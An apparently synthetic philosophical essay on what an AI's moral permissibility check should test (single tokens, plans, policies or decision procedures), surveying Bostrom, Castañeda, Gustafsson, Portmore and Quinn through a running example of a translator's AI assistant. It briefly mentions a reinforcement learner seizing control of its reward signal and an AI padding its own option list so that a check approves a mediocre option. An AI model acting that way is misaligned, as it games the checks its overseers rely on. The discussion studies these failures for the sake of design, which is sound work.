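# What an AI's Moral Permissibility Check Should Evaluate: Outputs, Plans, Policies or Decision Procedures

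## What a moral permissibility check is and what it might evaluate

A moral permissibility check is a test of which options an artificial intelligence (AI) system may morally take. An act is permissible if doing it would not be wrong. On most moral views, spending a Sunday afternoon reading a novel is permissible, even though spending it at a food bank would do more good. An AI subject to such a check could still pursue the goals its makers or users gave it, as long as it chose only permissible options.

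A moral permissibility check needs a list of options to test. This list is the AI's action space, and the options that pass make up the approved set. Moral philosophers have written a great deal about how to judge the options on such a list, but what should go on it is less obvious. The check could evaluate the next word the AI writes, the course of action that word belongs to, the AI's whole way of responding to situations, or the program that produces its choices. Two checks that use the same moral theory and the same facts can still approve different behavior because they test different lists.

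### Bostrom's two proposals

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than humans, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what final goal people should give such a machine if they could give it any goal. He was wary of writing in a fixed moral code, because philosophers disagree about the right ethical theory, past societies accepted practices that now look monstrous, and a code that nobody could revise would make any mistakes in it permanent. He preferred to describe the right standard indirectly and leave the machine to work out its content.

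Bostrom's main example is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that the machine carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), which is roughly what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and had matured further in each other's company. The machine would act only where those wishes agree. But even these improved wishes might be morally odious, so Bostrom also considers a proposal he calls moral rightness, which gives the AI the goal of doing what is morally right and relies on its superior intellect to find out which actions qualify. If the AI concludes that there are no moral truths of the required kind, it falls back on CEV or shuts itself down. However, the morally right action could be extremely harmful to human beings.

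Bostrom therefore describes a less demanding goal, the moral permissibility model. Under this model, the AI considers only the actions that are morally permissible for it and is to "take one that humanity's CEV would prefer". In an endnote, Bostrom observes that such an AI would never do anything impermissible, yet might protect human interests better than one that always did the morally best thing.

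The AI must undergo a controlled shutdown instead of pursuing the goal if some part of the instruction has no well-specified meaning, if people are radically confused about what it means, if moral realism (the view that there are objective moral truths) is false, or if people acted impermissibly in creating an AI with this goal. Bostrom wants the AI to judge its own creation using an objective sense of permissibility. A doctor who prescribes a drug she believes will cure her patient acts permissibly in one ordinary sense, but if the patient has an allergy she doesn't know about and dies, she has acted impermissibly in the objective sense. Using the objective sense lets the AI draw on knowledge its makers presumably lacked. The last sentence of the goal tells the AI to follow the instruction's intended meaning.

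The instruction does not define "action". Bostrom raises the general problem in an endnote to the previous chapter, about a different kind of agent, where he asks "what exactly should count as an action". He contrasts basic motor commands, such as sending an electric pulse along a numbered output channel, with higher-level actions, such as keeping a camera centered on a face. He settles for motor commands when defining ideal behavior, but expects that engineers building a working system will need some kind of hierarchical planning and will then have to consider how to evaluate higher-level actions as well.

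The permissibility goal raises the same question, and its shutdown clause makes the question awkward. Read strictly, the clause requires the AI to switch itself off if "actions" has no well-specified meaning. Appealing to the intended meaning helps only if the people who gave the instruction had some size of action in mind.

### The parts of a check

A permissibility check has the same three parts under any moral theory: a set of options, a way of identifying what matters morally about each option, and a rule that uses this information to select the permissible ones. What matters may be an option's expected consequences or a feature such as being a lie or breaking a promise.

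Bostrom's account of an ideal decision-maker shows how evaluation depends on a set of options. For each possible action, the agent multiplies the probability of each possible world, given its evidence and that action, by the value of that world, and adds up the products. In symbols, V(a) = Σ P(w | E, a) × U(w), where a is the action, w ranges over possible worlds, E is the agent's evidence, P is probability and U is value. The agent then performs the action with the highest total. The formula does not generate the possible actions, so somebody has to supply them before the calculation can start.

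The list also cannot contain everything the system does. Bostrom thinks it should ideally include internal acts such as writing a string to working memory, because these can have important consequences. But evaluating any action takes many computing operations, and if the system had to evaluate each of those operations first, it could never begin. He therefore proposes evaluating only "a limited number of significant action possibilities", which some heuristic selects. In a working system, the moral result thus depends partly on this heuristic, which runs before any moral evaluation.

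The evaluation can also have gaps. The philosopher William D’Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI counts as morally aligned only if its rules can judge almost any behavior it might engage in, and quickly enough to be useful. He imagines an AI with four options whose rules rate A as pretty good and B as pretty bad but do not cover C and D. If the AI ignores morality and chooses among all four on some other basis, it won't reliably act morally. If it takes A, the best option it can rate, it may miss a much better option in C or D. This seems right, but "almost any behavior" is a clear standard only once someone has decided what counts as a single behavior. A set of rules might cover every sentence an AI could write and still not cover a month-long campaign made up of those sentences.

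### Four things a check could evaluate

Suppose Ruth, a freelance translator, goes into hospital for two weeks and asks an AI assistant to handle her correspondence. A client writes to ask why a translation is late. It is late because Ruth forgot about it.

The assistant's primitive output is the smallest thing it emits by choice. For a system built on a language model, this is one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. For a robot, it would be one motor command. A check on primitive outputs decides whether the assistant may write "Unfortunately" next, then whether it may write the word after that, and so on to the end of the message.

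A plan is a sequence of actions meant to reach a goal. The assistant might plan to apologize to the client today, ask a colleague of Ruth's to translate the remaining pages, and send the finished work on Friday. A check on plans treats that whole sequence as one option and compares it with other sequences, such as stalling the client until Ruth comes home.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to every situation the AI may meet, including many that will never arise. The assistant's policy covers how it handles the client's letter, the angry reply that may follow, and a stranger's request for Ruth's bank details. Two policies can produce the same two weeks of correspondence and still differ morally, because under one of them the assistant would have given the bank details to anyone who asked.

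A decision procedure is the program or method the AI uses to make its choices, including the check itself. Bostrom similarly distinguishes an agent function, which maps each possible history of interaction to an action, from an agent program, the algorithm that computes those actions. Many programs can compute the same function. For example, the assistant might draft five replies, test each for honesty and send the best, or it might look up the same replies in an enormous table. Its policy would be identical either way, but the two procedures would differ in the computing resources they use and in how easily Ruth could find out why a message was sent. A check at this level determines which programs the AI may run, which becomes a practical question once an AI can modify itself.

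### States, rewards and action values

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, has terms for describing choices made over time. In each cycle, the agent acts on its environment and then receives an observation. The observation includes a reward, which is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. A state describes the agent's situation in enough detail to determine how likely each result of its actions is. For the assistant, the state would include the contents of the inbox and whatever it has already promised to people. A policy assigns actions to states.

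The action value of an action is the expected total reward from taking it in the current state and then following a stated policy until the end. This is the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ, where r₁ is the first reward after the action and rₙ is the last.

An action value means little unless we know which policy the assistant follows afterward. Suppose the assistant tells the client that the translation will arrive on Friday, and the message calms the client, which adds 1. If the assistant's policy is to chase unfinished work, the translation arrives on time and adds 8, so the message has an action value of 9. If its policy is only to answer mail, the translation doesn't arrive on Friday and Ruth loses the client, which subtracts 6, so the same message has an action value of −5.

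Bostrom discusses reinforcement learners partly to warn against them, because a sufficiently intelligent one would try to take control of its own reward signal. A permissibility check can use the same arithmetic with moral value in place of reward, but the warning still applies to any AI that pursues the score for its own sake.

### Rules for approval

The last part of a check is the rule that decides which options pass. Suppose the assistant has three possible replies to the client, and we give each one an invented figure for the total good it would do for everyone affected. The figure for the promise assumes the assistant keeps it.

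| Reply | Value | Maximizing rule | Slack of 1 | "Never lie" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame a computer failure (a lie) | 10 | approved | approved | rejected |
| Promise delivery on Friday | 9 | rejected | approved | approved |
| Admit that Ruth forgot | 8 | rejected | rejected | approved |

Under a maximizing rule, an option is permissible only if no other option on the list scores higher. Under a rule with slack, options that fall short of the best by no more than a set amount, here 1, are also permissible. Under a constraint-based rule, an option is permissible if it violates no prohibition, regardless of its total score. Such rules are typical of deontology, the family of moral theories built on duties and prohibitions. D'Alessandro notes that deontology appeals to engineers because logicians have already developed formal systems for reasoning about obligation, and language models have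 shown promise at sorting acts into deontological categories. But he argues that an AI governed by standard versions of deontology need not be especially safe.

Constraints can also rule out every option. In a comment on *Superintelligence 24* by KatjaGrace (2015), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, a reader called Vaniver imagined an AI that foresees everything and must do no harm. If it runs a simulation to find a cancer cure, it uses electricity, and Vaniver put the toll of coal power at about a hundred lives per terawatt-hour. If it doesn't run the simulation, people die of cancer. Another reader, rlsj, replied that such a rule always allows doing nothing, because an idle agent causes none of the harm that follows. They disagree partly about whether the rule has to judge inaction.

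Under a maximizing rule, at least one option is always permissible if the number of options is finite. If there are infinitely many, there may be no best one. Bostrom suggests that a moral rightness AI might then pick any action astronomically better than the best a human would have chosen.

The freedom the check leaves depends heavily on the moral rule it applies. Bostrom points out that if morality only requires conformity to a few basic constraints, human wishes can shape much of what the AI does, but if only the best action is permissible, they may have no influence. His example is hedonistic consequentialism, which permits an action only if no other feasible action would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. An AI that followed this theory might convert the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter organized to generate pleasure as efficiently as possible, and probably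 kill everyone in the process. Bostrom would rather set aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals and give up the other hundred billion galaxies, but a maximizing rule forbids this compromise.

A rule with slack of one part in a hundred billion would permit preserving the Milky Way, if the galaxies count equally. But Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, objects to measuring the loss as a fraction. The preserved galaxy might hold 10²⁴ thriving beings where 10⁴⁵ even happier ones could have lived. He asks how anyone who gives great weight to morality could choose to preserve it, though he shares Bostrom's intuitive preference for doing so. Anyone who writes slack into a check therefore has to say whether it is a share of the total or an absolute amount.

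Under a maximizing rule, whether an option passes depends heavily on the other options listed, because it must score at least as high as all of them. If we add a fourth option, with a value of 15, in which the assistant asks Ruth's colleague to finish the translation tonight and then sends it tomorrow with an apology, the maximizing rule approves only that option. The lie it previously approved becomes impermissible, although nothing about the lie has changed. The rule with a slack of 1 also rejects all three original replies, while "Never lie" still approves the promise and the admission. The fourth option is a plan rather than a single message, so it appears only if the list includes plans. But listing a plan alongside the messages it contains leads to contradictions, because the options then overlap.

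## How the list of alternatives changes the verdict

Two options overlap when taking one is a way of taking the other. If Ruth's assistant sends the client an apology, it also sends the client a message, so a list that contains both "send a message" and "send an apology" covers the same behavior twice. Philosophers call the more specific act a version of the less specific one. In the 1960s, Lars Bergström and Hector-Neri Castañeda noticed that versions cause trouble for act consequentialism, the theory that an act is right if and only if no alternative to it has a better outcome. An agent can usually do an act in several ways, some of which turn out much better than others. The problem of act versions is that the act can therefore come out right when compared with one set of alternatives and wrong when compared with another.

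### Castañeda's argument

Castañeda's *A Problem for Utilitarianism* (1968) argues that utilitarianism is self-contradictory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) reconstructs his argument from two principles. The first is that if an agent ought to do both A and B, then they ought to do A and they ought to do B. The second, which Castañeda thought every form of utilitarianism shares, is that an agent ought to do an act if and only if it would bring about a greater balance of good over bad than any alternative open to them.

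Suppose a teacher called Tom can help his students most by opening the window, which lets in fresh air, and shutting the door, which keeps out noise. The contradiction takes four steps:

1. Opening the window and shutting the door would do more good than anything else open to Tom, so he ought to do both.
2. Therefore he ought to open the window, and he ought to shut the door.
3. If he ought to open the window, then opening it must do more good than any alternative, including shutting the door.
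4. If he ought to shut the door, then shutting it must do more good than any alternative, including opening the window.

Steps 3 and 4 cannot both be true. Castañeda's own remedy was to weaken the principle about good and bad, so that doing the most good would be enough to make an act obligatory but would not be necessary. This blocks the last two steps but leaves open what an act needs to be obligatory.

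Bergström replied that Tom's two acts are not alternatives, because Tom can both open the window and shut the door. Two acts are alternatives in the morally relevant sense, he argued, only if doing one rules out doing the other. *Binary act consequentialism* (Gustafsson 2024) uses Bergström's notion of an alternative-set, a set of acts of which the agent must do at least one and can do at most one. The set has to cover every possibility because an agent who could avoid all the acts in it could do something else, and the outcome of that would matter too.

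This deals with the window and the door, but one act can belong to several sets of alternatives. Dag Prawitz and Fred Westphal tried to rescue the original principles by attaching a time to each act, so that an act is compared only with other acts the agent could do at that time. Harold Zellner found a counterexample. It would be best for Tom to drive to campus and teach, second best to lend his car to a couple for a date, and worst to drive to campus and skip his class. If he drove to campus, he would skip the class. Driving to campus and lending the car exclude each other, as Bergström requires. Yet driving to campus has a worse outcome than lending the car, while driving to campus and teaching has a better one.

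### One report, two lists

Gustafsson gives an even simpler case. You can walk and talk, walk without talking, or not walk. Walking and talking would be best, not walking second best, and walking without talking worst, but if you walked, you wouldn't talk. If the list is "walk" and "don't walk", you ought not to walk, because you would walk in silence, which is worse than not walking. If the list is "walk and talk", "walk without talking" and "don't walk", then not walking is wrong, because walking and talking would be better. Both lists are alternative-sets, so not walking is obligatory relative to one and wrong relative to the other.

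Suppose Ruth translated a report before going into hospital, and her AI assistant notices that she got a figure wrong. Sending the report with a correction is worth 3, sending nothing is worth 2, and sending it without a correction is worth 1. The assistant can add the correction, but if it sends the report it will leave the correction out, because it has learned not to criticize Ruth's work in front of clients. A maximizing rule gives the following verdicts.

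| Option | Value | List of two | List of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send | 1 | rejected | – |
| Send with a correction | 3 | – | approved |
| Send without a correction | 1 | – | rejected |
| Send nothing | 2 | approved | rejected |

The moral theory, the facts and the values are the same for both lists, but the client gets nothing with the list of two and a corrected report with the list of three. "Send" is worth 1 only on actualism, the view that we should judge an act by what the agent would go on to do. On possibilism, which judges it by the best the agent could go on to do, "Send" would be worth 3 and both lists would give the same verdict.

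The right list of alternatives is not obvious. Carlson (1995), in *Alternatives and Consequentialist Principles*, points out that someone who knew every empirical fact, and exactly what the agent was able to do, would still have to work out which actions count as alternatives. The natural answer is that every action the agent can perform counts. Carlson eventually accepts this answer, though he grants that it causes more problems than one might expect.

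### Testing only the most specific options

Portmore (2016), in *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility*, shows what goes wrong if a check tests every option in the same way. He starts with cases in which the options with the best outcomes are also the best in every other morally relevant respect, such as fairness and keeping promises. In these cases, an option seems to be permissible if and only if it has the best outcome. It also seems that if you may take one option, and cannot do so without taking a second, you may take the second too. For example, if you may bake a pumpkin pie, you may bake a pie.

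Sending the report with a correction has the best outcome, so it is permissible. The assistant cannot send the report with a correction without sending the report, so sending the report is also permissible. But if the assistant sent the report, it would leave out the correction, so sending the report doesn't have the best outcome and is impermissible. This contradiction affects far more than act consequentialism, since outcomes matter to some degree in almost every moral theory. Portmore adds that replacing "best" with "good enough" makes no difference. A check with slack therefore has the same problem.

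Portmore gives the example of a doctor who can give a patient the proper dose of a drug, which would cure him, an improper dose, which would kill him, or no dose. If she injected him, she would use the improper dose, because she is forming the intention to kill him. Portmore thinks it would be absurd to deny that she may give the proper dose, so she must also be permitted to give an injection, even though her injection would be fatal.

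The standard way to get this result is maximalism, which Holly Goldman (now Holly Smith) first formulated in 1978. An act is maximally specific if and only if the agent, in that situation, can't perform it together with any voluntary act they wouldn't already be doing. Maximalists apply the moral test only to maximally specific acts, and they count a less specific act as permissible if and only if some permissible act includes it. Brown (2017), in *Maximalism and the structure of acts*, notes that the test can be consequentialist or not. A Kantian could ask whether a maximally specific act conforms to a universalizable maxim.

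In the report case, if we treat the three detailed options as maximally specific, maximalism approves "send with a correction" and rejects the other two. It then approves "send", because sending is part of the approved option. Critics find this last step hard to accept because the assistant would leave the correction out, so a check that approves "send" seems to approve a mistake.

Portmore replies that the critics have not said enough about the agent. If the assistant can ensure the correction by deciding on it now, it should do so and send the report, and approving "send" is correct. If the correction will be missing whatever the assistant decides now, "send with a correction" isn't one of its present options and should come off the list. "Send" then fails the check, as the critics want. I think this reply mostly succeeds, but it means that nobody can draw up the check's list of options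 without first working out how far the AI's present decision controls its later behavior.

Under maximalism, permissibility also transfers only from specific acts to the more general acts they involve. Portmore rejects the reverse view, that an act is permissible if it involves doing something permissible. He may feed his daughter, and feeding her shards of glass involves feeding her, so the view would permit him to feed her glass. An engineer would make the same mistake by having a check approve "send the report" and then treating every way of sending it as approved.

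### Testing every option

Portmore calls the rival view omnism. On this view, any option, however general or specific, is permissible if and only if it has the feature that makes acts right, and that feature is why it is permissible. He thinks nearly all the moral theories philosophers have proposed, including standard utilitarianism, Kantianism and egoism, are versions of omnism.

The objection to omnism is that it leads to the contradiction above. An omnist can avoid this by saying that what makes an option right is being part of a maximally specific option with the best outcome. The verdicts then match those of maximalism. Portmore objects that this gives a strange explanation of why the best maximally specific option is permissible. Sending the report with a correction is permissible because it is best, and the fact that it is also part of a best option seems irrelevant.

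The other option is to give up the principle that if an act is permitted, so is everything it includes. Nair works out the drawbacks of doing so in *Three Forms of Actualist Direct Consequentialism*. He compares three theories that judge every act directly by its own outcome, using a case with the same structure as the report. He counts two acts as alternatives if the agent can do either one but not both, so each act is compared with every act it excludes and nobody has to pick out a single list. His results apply to the report as follows.

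| Theory | Send with a correction | Send | Send nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory if better than not doing it (Bentham, on one reading) | obligatory | not obligatory | obligatory |
| Obligatory if better than every alternative (G. E. Moore) | obligatory | not obligatory | not obligatory |
| Permissible if no alternative is better (recent writers) | permissible | not permissible | not permissible |

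On all three theories, the status of sending with a correction does not carry over to sending. Nair finds the principle they violate plausible and counts this against them, but he thinks Moore's theory is the best of the three. It never makes two acts obligatory unless doing both is also obligatory. But Moore's theory works badly as a permissibility check. If we add the usual assumption that an act is permissible whenever refraining from it isn't obligatory, the theory implies that the assistant is obligated to send the report with a correction and also permitted to send nothing.

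The theory in the last row has a different drawback. It rejects both "send" and "send nothing", although the assistant has to do one or the other. A check that decided whether to send before deciding how would approve neither option.

### Comparing each act with not doing it

Gustafsson defends the theory in the first row, which he calls binary act consequentialism. On this view, the only alternative to a voluntary act is not doing it. The act is wrong if it would turn out worse than not doing it, and right otherwise. It is obligatory if it would turn out better. Every act therefore has its own list of two alternatives, doing it and not doing it, and all of these lists count.

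Bergström had objected that the view produces conflicting obligations. He imagined Hamlet choosing whether to marry. It would be best if Hamlet married Ophelia, second best if he didn't marry, and worst if he married someone else. Marrying Ophelia is better than not marrying her, so he ought to marry her. But if he married, he would marry someone else, so not marrying is better than marrying, and he also ought not to marry. In the same way, the assistant ought to send the report with a correction and also ought to send nothing.

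Gustafsson accepts that such conflicts occur but denies that they are a problem. An agent can avoid violating an obligation either by fulfilling it or by acting so that it no longer exists. If the assistant sent the report with a correction, sending the report would be worth 3 because it would include the correction, and the assistant would no longer be obliged to send nothing. So there is one course on which it does nothing wrong, and that course is the best one. Carlson had argued that a theory cannot guide an agent if its verdicts depend on what the agent is going to do, because nobody can deliberate about what to do while already knowing what they will do. Gustafsson replies that the agent only needs to know how each combination of acts would turn out.

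Jacob Ross raises a more troubling objection. In his example, Ace is about to give his three-year-old granddaughter a glass of arsenic by accident. He could instead give her water, or he could give her drain cleaner, bleach or ammonia, any of which would injure her terribly but not kill her. Each of these is better than what Ace will otherwise do, so binary consequentialism implies that he ought to give her drain cleaner, and it implies the same about bleach and ammonia. Gustafsson points out that Ace also ought to give her water, and that if he gives her drain cleaner, he acts wrongly by failing to do so. Giving her water is the only option that involves no wrongdoing. Gustafsson adds that maximalists who accept actualism face similar verdicts when the choices come one after another.

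This defense works for an agent who considers all the verdicts together, as Gustafsson thinks a conscientious agent would, but not for a check that evaluates one proposed act at a time and lets the AI perform whatever passes. With arsenic as the default, such a check would approve the drain cleaner. To use the binary view safely, a check would have to evaluate everything the AI would do or fail to do if it took the option, and reject the option if any of it was wrong.

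Gustafsson also argues directly for his view. It seems true by definition that you ought to do an act if and only if not doing it is wrong. But a list with more than two items never includes "not doing it", because that overlaps with all the other items. If sending with a correction is the best of three options, then failing to send with a correction should be wrong, but the theory can't judge it because it isn't on the list. Maximalists fill the gap with a derivative sense of "ought", described in Bykvist's *Normative Supervenience and Consequentialism* (2003), in which you ought to do an act if you cannot do what you ought to do without it. Gustafsson objects that this splits the explanation of wrongness, since some acts are then wrong because of their outcomes and others because of how they relate to different acts. That may be a defect in a theory of what makes acts wrong, but it matters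 less for a permissibility check, which needs a correct list of approved options even if producing it takes two kinds of explanation.

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter proposed combining the views by using long lists to decide what to do at a given time and two-item lists to decide whether to do a particular act. Gustafsson shows that this leads back to a contradiction. In the report case, sending nothing would be wrong on the long list but not on the short one.

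### Comparing whole combinations of acts

Ten years before his defense of the binary view, Gustafsson proposed combinative consequentialism, which compares exhaustive combinations of acts. A combination is exhaustive if the agent can perform all the acts in it together without performing any others. For the assistant, one combination contains sending the report, sending it with a correction, and everything else it would be doing in that case. Another contains sending nothing and everything else it would be doing in that case. The best combination is right, and the status of an individual act depends on whether the agent can perform it as part of a right combination.

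The theory was partly a response to cases in which an agent could decide on two successive acts at once, or on one now and the other later, with different results. Gustafsson argued that maximalism cannot always give the right prescriptions in these cases. Combinations can distinguish between these two ways of deciding.

Gustafsson himself raises the main objection to combinative consequentialism, which is that it departs from act consequentialism because what it evaluates is no longer an act. But he also says that it is practically equivalent to the binary view, in that an agent does something wrong on one theory exactly when the agent does something wrong on the other. If he is right, the combinative view looks easier to build into a machine. An engineer designing a check has no particular reason to remain an act consequentialist, and a check on combinations wouldn't approve the drain cleaner.

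### Splitting options

Maximalism and the combinative view both need a detailed list, but it isn't clear how detailed. The assistant can send the report at noon or a second later, and in one typeface or another. Chappell argues in *Option Ranges* that options can be divided without end. If an agent's options are A and B, we can redescribe them as "A done in this way", "A done in some other way" and B, then divide each of those again. Even a paralyzed man who can only move one finger slightly has indefinitely many options, because that movement might be part of a month spent tapping out the *Iliad* in Morse code. Chappell concludes that nobody can ever know that an option is the best available, and that act consequentialism is therefore useless.

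Portmore stops dividing an option, and counts it as maximal, once the only more specific options are equivalent to it in every morally relevant respect. If you will win a million dollars for thinking of a number greater than 10, and nothing else is at stake, then thinking of 11 is specific enough. On this definition, the assistant's list can leave out the typeface if it makes no difference to anyone. Chappell would answer that we cannot know in advance which details make no difference. The typeface might make a 1 look like a 7. This seems correct, but it is a reason to be cautious about any particular list and doesn't show that every list is worthless.

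Splitting an option can also change a verdict even when the extra detail has no moral importance. Suppose a rule approves any option whose value is at least the average of the values on the list. If the options are worth 10, 4 and 0, the average is about 4.7, and the rule rejects the option worth 4. Now suppose the option worth 0 is doing nothing, and the engineer splits it into three options: doing nothing while facing north, while facing south and while facing up. The values are now 10, 4, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 2.8, and the rule approves the option worth 4. An AI that drew up its own list could get almost any mediocre option approved by adding enough bad ones.

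Bykvist recognizes that someone could define "good enough" by averaging, but he finds it alien to consequentialism for the sheer number of alternatives to matter. To exclude such theories, he suggests the condition that if every available outcome in two situations has the same value, all the options in both situations should have the same status. But the averaging rule satisfies this condition, because when all the values are equal, every option equals the average and passes. A stronger condition would require that splitting an option into versions of equal value never changes the verdict on any other option. The averaging rule fails this condition, while the maximizing rule and rules with slack satisfy it.

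But the list still affects the verdicts of these rules when the versions differ in value, as they do in the report case. Under a rule with a slack of 1, "send" passes on the list of two, because its value of 1 is only 1 below that of sending nothing. The assistant may then send the report, which it will do without the correction. On the list of three, the best option is worth 3, so sending without the correction falls 2 short and fails.

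Bykvist also mentions an absolute version of "good enough", on which an act is right if its outcome is above a fixed level. The other items on the list then don't affect the verdict, but how we describe the act still does. If the level is 2.5, "send with a correction" passes and "send" doesn't.

### When nothing passes

In *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable?*, Gustafsson (2019) argues that an agent may be unable to act rightly even though a maximizing rule always permits something on a finite list. He proposes the Principle of Satisfiability, which requires that in every possible situation with finitely many available acts, at least one of them would not be wrong if the agent performed it. Objective act consequentialism, which judges acts by what would actually happen, violates this principle.

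In his example, you are choosing between investment banking and volunteering. You are selfish, so you will become a banker and do little good with your money. If you were the kind of person who chose to volunteer, you would be less selfish, and if you had then become a banker instead, you would have given generously and done even more good.

| | What you will do | If you chose to volunteer | If that less selfish person chose banking |
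|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | banker | volunteer | banker |
| Value | 1 | 2 | 3 |

As things stand, becoming a banker is wrong because volunteering would do more good. But if you volunteered, becoming a banker would do more good, so volunteering would be wrong. Volunteering is therefore in the approved set when you choose, but it would no longer be there if you volunteered.

Describing the acts more finely doesn't help. We could distinguish selfish banking from generous banking, and generous banking wouldn't be wrong if you did it. But you can currently choose only between selfish banking and volunteering, and neither would be right if you did it, because selfish banking is worse than volunteering, and if you volunteered, the better option of generous banking would be open to you. Gustafsson also considers holding your psychology fixed while we imagine you choosing differently, which would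 block the example. He rejects this because we would have to imagine you choosing against your own judgment and desires, which is a poor basis for evaluating the choice.

A slack of 1 would make either career permissible in this example, since each would fall short of its rival by exactly 1. But for any fixed amount of slack, we could widen the gaps between the values until it was too small.

When the list of alternatives is infinite, the approved set can be empty. Portmore imagines that you can think of any number you like, and God will give you and your loved ones that many days in heaven. Whatever number you choose, a larger one would have been better, so a maximizing rule rejects every option. Portmore accepts that you have no permissible option. Similarly, Gustafsson restricts his principle to finite cases because it is arguably plausible that every act would be wrong when each is worse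 than some other. This may be only a curiosity for a person choosing a number, but an AI required to take only permissible options would have nothing it was allowed to do.

Whether slack solves this depends on how the values grow. If each number is worth that many days, a slack of ten days doesn't help, because you could always have chosen a number eleven higher. A percentage doesn't help either, because you could always have doubled your number. But if the values are 9, 9.9, 9.99 and so on, approaching 10 without reaching it, any positive amount of slack makes infinitely many options permissible, even though there is still no best one.

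Portmore doubts that anyone has an unlimited series of options, since some numbers may be too large for a person to think of. The doubt is even stronger for an AI with a limit on how many tokens it can write, because its possible messages are finite in number, although far too many for a check to test them all.

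## Checking single outputs or whole plans

An assistant built on a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce 10⁵⁰⁰ different 100-token messages. A check on primitive outputs, which here are single tokens, would only have to test 100,000 options at a time, but a single token contains almost no information that a moral test could use.

Suppose Ruth's assistant is about to write the word "Monday". If the sentence so far is "Ruth sent you the file on", and she never sent it, the word completes a lie. After "Ruth comes home on", the same word may complete a true and helpful sentence. Each earlier word in the lie could also have been part of an honest sentence. Even the finished sentence would deceive nobody if the assistant then explained that it had decided not to use this excuse.

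Motor commands have the same problem. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes a standard robot design with three layers. The top layer generates goals such as "deliver package", the middle layer converts them into tasks such as "pick up object", and the bottom layer converts tasks into movements such as "move arm up". That last command could be identical whether the robot is handing over a package or hitting someone.

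Some primitive outputs, such as the command that sends a message or the one that releases the brake of a truck on a hill, matter a great deal because of their circumstances and consequences. A check can't evaluate such a command without a description of what the system would be doing by issuing it, and there are usually many possible descriptions.

### One event or many acts

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man who moves his arm up and down, works a pump, fills a house's tank with poisoned water and poisons the people who live there. Anscombe holds that all these phrases describe one action. Donald Davidson takes the same view in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). If someone flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler outside, Davidson counts one event with several descriptions. The event is intentional under the description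 "turning on the light" but not under "alerting the prowler".

Alvin Goldman disagrees in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970). On his view, an act is a person's having a certain property at a certain time, so flipping the switch, turning on the light and alerting the prowler are three different acts. He argues that if flipping the switch and turning on the light were one act, they would have the same effects, but only flipping the switch caused the light to go on. Davidson's defenders can reply that turning on the light also caused the light to go on, and that saying so sounds wrong only because it is useless as an explanation. They also object that Goldman's view implies far too many acts, since flipping the switch quickly and flipping it with the left hand would be two more.

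These views imply different inputs for a check. Suppose the assistant sends the client one email. By sending it, the assistant answers the client's question, reveals that Ruth is in hospital, and breaks a promise to keep her illness private.

For Anscombe and Davidson, the check approves or rejects a single action, and the engineer has to supply every morally relevant description of it. A check that receives only the description "answers the client's question" will approve the action even if it also breaks a promise. For Goldman, the check judges three acts and may reach different verdicts on them, so the engineer also needs a rule for combining the verdicts, such as allowing an output only if every act the assistant would perform by producing it is permissible.

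In practice, the difference is smaller than it looks. A check runs before the assistant acts, when there is no event to examine yet, so on both views it has to work from descriptions and will make mistakes if an important one is missing. The dispute matters more for moral rules that depend on what an agent intends, because the agent may intend an event under one description but not under another.

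### When verdicts on steps and wholes diverge

A check can have a full description of every step and still give the wrong verdict on the whole plan. Warren Quinn's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990) contains the best-known example. A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. The increases are so small that he can't feel the difference between adjacent settings.

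Each step looks like a good deal, because he gains $10,000 and feels no worse. But at the highest settings he is in such agony that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0. His preferences are circular, because he prefers each setting to the one before it but prefers 0 to 1,000.

Quinn argues that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step will still look attractive when he gets there. This means rejecting the view that a rational person always does whatever best serves their preferences at the time.

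Other philosophers have tried to solve the puzzle without giving up that view. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy (1997) argue that one setting can be worse than another even if the man can't tell them apart by comparing them directly. If we count each payment as 1, a thousand steps earn him 1,000. If he would rather be back at setting 0, the pain must count for more than 1,000 in total, or more than 1 per step on average. So at least one step must add more pain than its payment makes up for, even if he can't tell the two settings apart, and he should refuse that step. The calculation assumes that pain and money fit on a single scale, which someone who accepts Quinn's description of the man's preferences could deny.

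Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore (2006) also defend consistent preferences. They think people are tempted to keep going because they treat very similar options as equally good, and that a rational person who saw where this leads would revise their preferences. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman (2012) side more closely with Quinn. They point out that many of our goals are vague, such as living a reasonably pain-free life. Someone who never stops will fail to achieve such a goal, even though no single step ruins it.

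These replies imply different remedies for an AI. Suppose a client pays Ruth slightly more for a shorter report, and her assistant shortens it one word at a time. No single cut makes the report unreadable, but several hundred will. If Arntzenius and McCarthy are right, a check on single cuts could work if it measured tiny losses accurately. If Quinn or Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, better measurement isn't enough, and the check has to evaluate the series of cuts. The case for better measurement is stronger when the losses add up on one scale, but a check that rounds tiny losses down to zero will fail whichever view is correct.

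Checking each step separately can also reject a good plan. A surgeon's incision wounds a patient, but the operation may save her life. Suppose the wound is worth −3, removing a tumor is worth 10, and doing nothing is worth 0. A check on the incision's immediate result ranks it below doing nothing, while a check on the whole operation values it at 7 and approves it. A check on steps could reach the same verdict if it credited the incision with everything that follows, as an action value does. But it would then have to predict the rest of the operation, so it would no longer be evaluating the incision alone.

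### Means and side effects

Applying some moral rules to a step requires knowing its purpose. The best known of these rules is the doctrine of double effect. Roughly, it allows an agent to cause harm as a side effect of pursuing a good goal if the good is large enough, but not to intend the harm as a goal or a means.

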